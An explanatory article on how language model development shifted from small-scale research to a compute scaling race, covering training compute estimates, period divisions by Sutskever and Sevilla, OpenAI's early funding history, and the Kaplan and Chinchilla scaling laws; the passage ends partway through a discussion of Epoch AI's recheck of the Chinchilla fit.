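# From research tinkering to a scaling race: how language model development changed between GPT-3 and the frontier models of 2026

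## Language models, training compute and how the history is divided into periods

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. It can produce an answer to a question, a news article or working computer code this way. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, works like this, as do the chat assistants that came after it.

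Before 2020, small research teams built most language models and made progress by trying out ideas. By 2026, a few companies train the strongest models on computers that hardly anyone else can afford, and many other developers follow them. Accounts of this change place the turning point in different years, mostly because they focus on different things. Understanding these accounts requires a few terms and one formula.

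### Parameters, tokens and loss

A modern language model is a neural network, a very long calculation made up mostly of multiplications and additions. Its result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Nearly all current models use a 2017 design called the transformer. A transformer's parameter count depends almost entirely on how many layers of calculation it has and on its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each piece of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the count as roughly 12 × layers × width². GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives about 174 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives OpenAI's round figure of 175 billion.

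Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one splits into several. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss researchers report is the average over a large amount of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would score 10.8. The average loss can't reach zero on real text, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word.

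Training repeats one step many times. The model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program computes the loss and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, uses a huge, general collection of text. Developers can then train the model further on narrower material. Before GPT-3, they normally did this separately for each task, with thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-3 could perform many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

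### How much computation a training run takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or one multiplication. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit for the speed of a chip. A short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working backwards through the network to find out how the parameters should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, attributes the doubling to the need to compute how the loss depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Kaplan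 and colleagues used the rule in 2020, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the transformer, still treats it as the usual convention.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues use a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a single such machine would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

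The rule leaves out attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with the earlier ones in the passage. The computation this takes grows with the length of the passage. For GPT-3, which handled up to 2,048 tokens at a time, it was about 1.4 percent of the total by the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues. The error can be larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, the rule should count only the active parameters, according to *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI systems. Text is counted each time the model trains on it.

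If a developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, an outsider can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed reached in real training. Epoch AI puts this share at 30 to 50 percent for large runs. In *AI and compute*, an analysis for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez (2018) tried both methods on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that many people credit with starting the deep learning boom in 2012. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The hardware method gave 0.0058, based on two graphics processors running for five and a half days at a third of their top speed. On these figures, GPT-3 took about 670,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

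The methods will not always agree so closely. Epoch AI puts the margin of error at a factor of 3 either way for its best-documented entries and a factor of about 31 for its "speculative" ones. It names GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as a speculative example because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be roughly 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3, though the ratio is reliable to only about one significant digit.

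### Sutskever's three ages

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he divided this history into three periods. He calls the years from 2012 to 2020 the age of research, when people in machine learning "would just tinker with stuff and try to get interesting results". Then came GPT-3 and the scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its parameters, data or training compute. By his account, everyone concluded that they should scale up, and the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025. He now expects a return to research, "just with big computers", because he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

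Sutskever put error bars on these years but did not say how wide they are. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes them to mean a few years either way. That much uncertainty makes the start and end of a five-year age hard to date.

The ages differ in how people decide what to do next. In an age of research, a company has to ask its researchers to look for new ideas, and they may not find any. Scaling gave companies a low-risk way to invest, because putting more data and compute into a known recipe produced a better model. Sutskever thinks the word "scaling" itself had an influence, because people could tell from it what to do. He also told Patel that scaling crowded out everything else, until there were more companies than ideas. He argued that good ideas had not needed vast machines, citing AlexNet, which used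 two graphics processors, and the transformer, for which no single experiment used more than 64.

This account is a participant's recollection, which he introduced as a perspective that might be true. He cited no measurement showing a break in 2020 or in 2025. He also has a stake in the third period, because he describes his own company as "squarely" an age-of-research company. It has raised $3 billion, much less than its larger rivals.

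### Three eras of measured compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They chose systems that were highly cited, historically important or a marked advance on earlier results. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, where a straight line means a constant doubling time.

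| Trend | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

Until 2010, training compute roughly kept pace with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. With deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, it began to grow much faster than chips improved. The large-scale era starts in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Systems of this class needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend would have suggested, while ordinary systems continued to follow that trend. Compute for the large systems then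 grew more slowly than compute for the ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the initial jump to large corporations becoming willing to pay for it. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero (2017), a later version of the Go program, and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

Sevilla and colleagues first separated large systems from regular ones by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce the split. Their rule counts a system as large if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. Changing the threshold made little difference to the doubling times, but they still say they are not confident in the distinction. Sixteen systems is also a small sample for a trend.

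Another difficulty for a history of language models is that the era begins with a program that plays Go. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line to 36 language systems alone, dating from 2009 to 2022, and found that training compute doubled about every 4.8 months over the whole span.

### Why OpenAI's estimate was 3.4 months

Four years earlier, Amodei and Hernandez had found much faster growth. In their sample of 15 systems, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues studied 31 systems from the same years and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The two estimates are close, so the dispute is mainly about how to interpret the period given what happened next.

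One reading is that a single trend slowed, with training compute doubling every 3.7 months before December 2017 and every 4.5 months after. The other is that there were two trends, and the OpenAI analysis fitted one line to both. That line was bound to be steep because it started among ordinary systems in 2012 and ended among the large Go programs in 2017. Without the large systems, the doubling time is 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after it, which is almost no change. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the reading with two trends, partly because the single line stopped fitting so soon. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, when the old pace would have produced about ten.

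Lyzhov also estimated that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, according to Sevilla and colleagues. GPT-3 opens Sutskever's age of scaling, but it therefore hardly stands out among the record training runs of AI as a whole. It does stand out among language models, because it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier one that used all its parameters on every token.

Epoch AI (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models, those at or near the best general capability of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is faster than the 9.9-month doubling time in the table, but the table's large-scale group includes Go programs as well as language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether growth sped up in 2020.

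### What a phase can be

At OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez divided their graph of training compute into four periods according to the hardware in use, from the years before graphics processors became common to the arrival of specialised chips and training spread over many of them. An addendum that reached back to 1959 used two periods, before and after 2012. Estimates of training compute have thus been divided into two, three and four periods, and Sutskever's division is not based on training compute.

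A phase is a period in which some feature of a field stays roughly the same and differs from what came before. For language models, that feature could be how much compute or money developers use, whether researchers look for new methods or enlarge a known one, or who takes part. The eras of Sevilla and colleagues are based on the resources developers use, but their data cover only the final training run of each system and leave out the trial runs before it. Such data would understate the compute used by a laboratory that put most of it into small experiments. Sutskever's ages are based on what researchers do. Neither division uses participation to set its dates, though Sevilla and colleagues note that the large-scale systems came from large corporations, and Sutskever complains that too many companies are doing the same thing.

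These features need not change in the same year. In 2017, DeepMind was already spending heavily on Go, while the researchers who developed the transformer used at most 64 processors per experiment and changed how people build language models. The return to research that Sutskever describes would change what researchers do while the computers stay as big as ever. Participation can also change on its own. If the leader in some method releases its model's parameters for anyone to download, many more groups can work with a strong model the next day without any change in training budgets.

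Spending, research practice and participation affect one another. A recipe that reliably turns compute into better models gives developers a reason to spend more, and rising costs exclude those who cannot pay. But these effects take time, perhaps years, so the date of a change in spending is weak evidence for the date of a change in research practice. Each needs its own kind of record: compute estimates for spending, papers and recollections for research practice, and a list of who trained which model and when for participation.

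## Research by tinkering: language models before GPT-3

Sutskever's "tinker" is too vague to check against the record, so this section defines tinkering as a small team running many cheap experiments without knowing which will work, then publishing the method that does. The team usually shows that its new method works by beating the best earlier score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

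*Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) is a good record of such work. The researchers trained English-to-Czech translation models, varying basic settings such as model size and the number of examples per training step. Their experiments took about four years of GPU (graphics processing unit) time in total. Their best model trained for eight days on eight GPUs and beat the winner of a 2017 translation contest on several automatic measures. That run used less than 5 percent of the total GPU time, and the rest went into finding out what worked.

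### The hardware behind the landmark models

The best-known results of the period needed little hardware.

| Model | Hardware | Training time | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 GPUs | 5.5 days | 11 |
| Transformer, larger version (2017) | 8 GPUs | 3.5 days | 28 |
| ELMo (2018) | 3 GPUs | 14 days | 42 |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 8 GPUs | about 1 month | about 240 |
| BERT, smaller version (2018) | 16 TPU chips | 4 days | 64 |

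The transformer's figures come from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the design. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) gives the figures for BERT and for ELMo, a model that supplied other language programs with representations of words. TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Chip-days show how much equipment a team needed, but they don't measure compute, because chips became faster over these years. The transformer was trained on 8 GPUs, well below Sutskever's ceiling of 64.

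GPT-1 already took a lot of compute to train by the standards of its field. Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *OpenAI GPT 1*, quotes OpenAI's remark that many earlier projects had trained on a single GPU. OpenAI released the model partly so that others could skip the training, which took a month.

A technical limit helps explain why so little was enough. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote to his OpenAI co-founders, including Elon Musk, that a large cluster had long let its owner run more experiments but not finish a single large one faster. An academic lab could therefore compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in a single run, and he thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI (2024) published the email during Musk's lawsuit against it.

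If Sutskever was right, the conditions that favoured tinkering were already disappearing three years before GPT-3. He was also asking for more GPUs, which gave him a reason to stress the change. In language research, at least, researchers could still train a landmark model on eight GPUs a year later.

### From the transformer to GPT-2

The Google researchers who designed the transformer wanted to improve machine translation. Earlier translation networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, so a chip can do much more of the training in parallel. The smaller version had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train on one machine.

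A small team could invent the transformer, but showing its importance took larger experiments. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that the transformer became famous only as people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He added that in the 1990s researchers with good ideas could run only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

GPT-1 applied the transformer to the unsettled question of how to learn from unlabelled text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues explained in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that researchers had tried several training objectives, and each did best on different tasks. Researchers also disagreed about how to transfer what a model had learned to a new task. The team first trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, going through the collection 100 times. They then added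 one small output layer and trained the model further on labelled examples of each task.

They kept the network unchanged between tasks by rearranging each task's input. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage, the question and one candidate answer into a single text, had the model score it, and repeated this for each candidate. The model had 12 layers and a width of 768, which by Kaplan's formula gives about 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. It set records on 9 of 12 tasks. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 86.5 percent, against 77.6 for the previous best. It did worse than the previous best on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 56 percent against 61.7.

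The GPT-1 project fits the definition of tinkering almost exactly. But its result was less comfortable for tinkerers, because one general model beat networks that other researchers had designed for particular tasks. Google's BERT, released later in 2018, learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. Its smaller version had 110 million parameters.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages because of worries about misuse. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. OpenAI kept the basic design and scaled it up, using a larger model and more text, a year before the age of scaling began by Sutskever's dating.

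### Baidu's error curves

By then, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had measured how the amount of training data affected a model's error. Their 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team took subsets of each training set, starting at around a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-out data. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

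In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error ≈ α × mᵝ

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the problem and the model, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Theoretical work had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation, β was about −0.128, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 8.5 percent, and halving the error takes about 225 times as much data. With a β of −0.5, halving the error would take four times as much.

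The curve has limits at both ends. With very little data, a model can do little better than guess, and with enough data, its error should level off at a minimum that no model can avoid. Between these limits, better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. This suggests that a better design reduces error once, while adding data keeps reducing it at the same slow rate. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress in design often depended on "unreliable epiphany", and they recommended larger datasets and more computation as a lower-risk complement. Sutskever made nearly the same argument for scaling eight years later.

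Few developers acted on it, for reasons that are partly guesswork. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that the Baidu work offered no efficient way to choose the model settings that would keep a developer on the curve. The slow rate of improvement must also have discouraged people. The translation data contained 4.5 million sentence pairs, and halving the error would have taken about a billion, which people would have had to translate first.

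Language modelling needs only raw text, and the Baidu group tested it too. But before GPT-1, a language model was usually a component of some other program, so lowering its error was less useful. I think this matters more than any neglect of the paper, since the group described the belief that more data and larger models help as already widespread. The group added a way to predict the gain. Kaplan and colleagues later did the same for transformers, with compute as one of the quantities.

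### The Bitter Lesson and an earlier race for scale

A month after GPT-2, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton stated the preference for computation as a general rule. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He wrote that most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building their own knowledge into a program seem like the best approach. This helps in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more of it becomes available for general methods to use.

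Sutton bases his argument on the falling price of computation, so it is a reason for researchers to choose some methods over others, but not for a company to spend a hundred times more than its rivals. The record training runs of the 2010s also grew much faster than prices fell.

Language research had already been through one race for scale. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed a translation workshop a chart in which accuracy kept rising as the training text grew to well over a trillion words. The system ran on more than a thousand processor cores. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe the talk in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, partly from the memory of one author who attended, and recall established academics panicking about their grant applications.

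Google's system used an n-gram model, which estimates the next word by counting how often it has followed the previous few words in a large collection of text. Several groups briefly competed to build such models from web-scale text. Google ended the contest in 2007 with a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3, though counting takes far less compute per token than training a transformer. Very large text collections and academics' dismay at industrial scale both predate GPT-3.

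For several years, large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, thanks to KenLM, an efficient program for building n-gram models. Saphra and colleagues conclude that gaps in scale are temporary, and they cite BERT as a newer example. Many small academic labs considered it out of reach in 2018, but it now runs on a laptop.

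The n-gram case gives their conclusion only limited support. Once Google had caught up with the hardware of its day, each further gain meant doubling the data and paying for more machines, so well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere. Academics caught up because the leader had slowed down. Compute for neural language models has since been doubling in less than a year, and cheaper hardware alone cannot close a gap that grows that fast.

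### AlphaGo, Dota and the case for more compute

The largest neural network projects of the 2010s were even less like tinkering, though they were about games rather than language. According to an email Sutskever sent in July 2017, DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs for AlphaGo from Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. These are a competitor's estimates, but even a much smaller number would far exceed the two GPUs used for AlexNet.

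OpenAI's own large project was a program for the video game Dota 2. In June 2017 it was working on a simplified version with one player on each side, and each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever expected the full game, with five players on each side, to need experiments at least ten times larger. In August the program beat top professionals at the simplified version.

The Dota work seems to have changed his mind about compute. In February 2016 he had told Musk that "we lack key ideas" and that massive clusters played a less important role. By June 2017 he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. The following month he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a purchase cost of up to $12 million. That month he also guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would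 take less than $10 billion in hardware.

OpenAI had decided that it needed enormous amounts of compute before it settled on language as the main use for it. Sutskever's route to AGI at the time was self-play, in which copies of a program improve by competing with one another. GPT-1's eight GPUs would have been little more than 1 percent of the 600 that OpenAI already had. In December 2018, two months before GPT-2, Sam Altman, another co-founder, sent Musk an update that began with Dota and robot hands, then mentioned fast progress on language and a hope of generating short stories the next year.

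### OpenAI's rivalry with Google and the 2019 restructuring

Rivalry with Google was part of OpenAI from the start. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook spent, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give.

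At first OpenAI's founders competed mainly for people, as one would expect in a field that depended on ideas. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to its staff, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk warned that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". Compute also came up in September 2016, when Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million.

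By 2018 the argument was about much larger sums of money. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million before compute. He suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He also questioned the habit of publishing research openly, since Google could copy any new method almost at once and run it at a scale OpenAI could not afford.

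According to OpenAI, the founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit structure, but talks broke down over how much control Musk would have. He left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

The people who wrote these emails were raising money and, later, fighting in court. OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its posts, and in *The truth Elon left out* it accused Musk of quoting selectively. The trial did not settle whose version was right, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right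 to appeal.

The messages are good evidence of what the founders believed about compute at the time, but not of whether they were right. The July 2017 email with the request for 5,000 GPUs also contained a prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company controlled by its nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive any returns beyond that. A year earlier Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times the investment for four or five large corporations. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 200 times a rough estimate of what GPT-3's final training run cost ($4.6 million).

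## Scaling laws: how progress became predictable enough to finance

In January 2020, six months after Microsoft's investment, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how a transformer's loss falls as developers scale it up. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already found power laws for training data. Kaplan and colleagues added the number of parameters and the training compute, and worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Several developers followed their recommendation. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that this split wasted compute, but no one properly explained the source of the error until 2024.

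### OpenAI's measurements

The OpenAI team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of training text. To measure the effect of data alone, they trained one 36-layer design on subsets of the text and stopped each run when its loss on held-out text no longer fell.

Many of the details that researchers had been adjusting by hand turned out to matter little. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected loss only slightly. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Using a transformer still mattered, because the LSTM, an older type of network, matched it on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

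Loss depended mainly on three quantities, each through a power law:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / tokens)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / compute)^0.050

Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. Each formula applies when the other quantities are not limiting performance, and the compute formula also assumes the best model size. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much a developer gains from scaling.

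| Quantity increased | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Training tokens | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute | 3% lower | 11% lower |

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

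These returns were small but steady. The compute formula held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, attributes the law's influence to this range rather than to the size of the exponents, because the range let people use small models to predict the performance of a large, expensive one. As loss on the training source fell, so did loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on.

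Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its individual molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, but Kaplan's team had no solid theory for any of its formulas. The team warned that this made it hard to know when to trust the formulas.

### Larger models before more data

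In the OpenAI fit, the best number of parameters grows as compute^0.73 and the amount of training text as compute^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

This seems to conflict with the table, where extra data lowers the loss more than extra parameters do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model also learns more from each token, so it needs less text and fewer training steps to reach a given loss. The data formula applies when the amount of text limits the model. A developer limited by a fixed compute budget can instead stop training early and use the saved compute for a larger model.

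Kaplan and colleagues recommended stopping training when the loss was still about 10 percent above its eventual level. They assumed the usual practice was to train to within about 2 percent of that level. They estimated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped early, would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also acknowledged that its formulas could not hold forever. If training text grows as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows, so the formulas must fail by the point where they cross. The paper put that point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published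 a few months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which was already within that margin of error.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says that the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it. Those models grew much faster than their training text did.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
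|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### DeepMind's correction

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, in the last row, to test a different split. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports results from more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in the analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

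They estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, using fewer tokens for the larger ones. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small to make good use of their text, and models to the right were trained on too little.

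The remaining method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

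The best split follows from the formula. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can only enlarge the model by giving up tokens. Replacing D with compute/(6N) and finding the lowest loss gives this condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a one percent increase in parameters lowers the loss by the same amount that a one percent cut in tokens raises it. The best N therefore grows as compute^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. DeepMind estimated the exponent at 0.50 and 0.49 with its first two methods and 0.46 with the formula, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. Repeating the fixed-budget method gave 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

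People took from this work a practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, compute is 120 × N², so GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, using more than ten times the compute that OpenAI used.

To test the prediction, the DeepMind team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. The three methods put the best size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so the team gave Chinchilla 70 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. On a reading test taken from high-school exams, Chinchilla scored 82.3 percent and Gopher 71.6. Chinchilla was also cheaper to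 run, since generating each token took about a quarter as much computation.

Comparing two large models is a weak test of a scaling law. The team also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, which improved results somewhat. On some measures, Chinchilla could also have benefited from test material in its extra training text. But the team also compared two smaller models trained with the same amount of computation, one with 2.8 billion parameters, the size its own law recommended, and one with 4.7 billion, the size OpenAI's law recommended. The 2.8-billion-parameter model performed better.

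### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run and lower it towards the end. OpenAI had used the same schedule for every run, lowering the rate over 131 billion tokens. After 5 billion tokens the rate had barely fallen, so a model measured at that point had a higher loss than it would have had with a schedule designed for 5 billion tokens.

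The explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. OpenAI had left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary because this gave a cleaner trend. They make up less than half a percent of GPT-3, but about 94 percent of one of OpenAI's smallest models, which has 2 layers and a width of 128. As models grow, the counted share rises from a few percent to nearly all of the parameters. The counted size therefore grows faster than the real size, which inflates the exponent.

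Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate models in OpenAI's size range and counted the parameters OpenAI's way. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and, from the same runs, got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the vocabulary parameters and 0.74 when they left them out.

Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's set-up and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two text collections, the exponent changed as follows:

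| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer and batch size for each model, without lowering the rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understated the computation by roughly 10 percent in the larger models and 90 percent in the smallest. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, so small models needed extra text to get through it, which made them appear to need more data than they did. Matching the learning rate to each run, as DeepMind had suggested, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last step brought it to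 0.50 without that change.

The two papers differ on how much of the error came from counting, partly because they start from different figures. OpenAI's raw measurements gave an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens per training step. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues start near the raw one. Both papers support DeepMind's split but reject its explanation of the error.

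The error also came from the small scale of the experiments. Vocabulary and warm-up account for a large share of a tiny model's training but a negligible share of a large one's. A trend that fits small runs well can therefore mispredict the large runs that scaling laws are meant to forecast.

### Checks on the Chinchilla law

The DeepMind paper also had a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of its graphs, then fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind's published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the paper's other two methods pointed to 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

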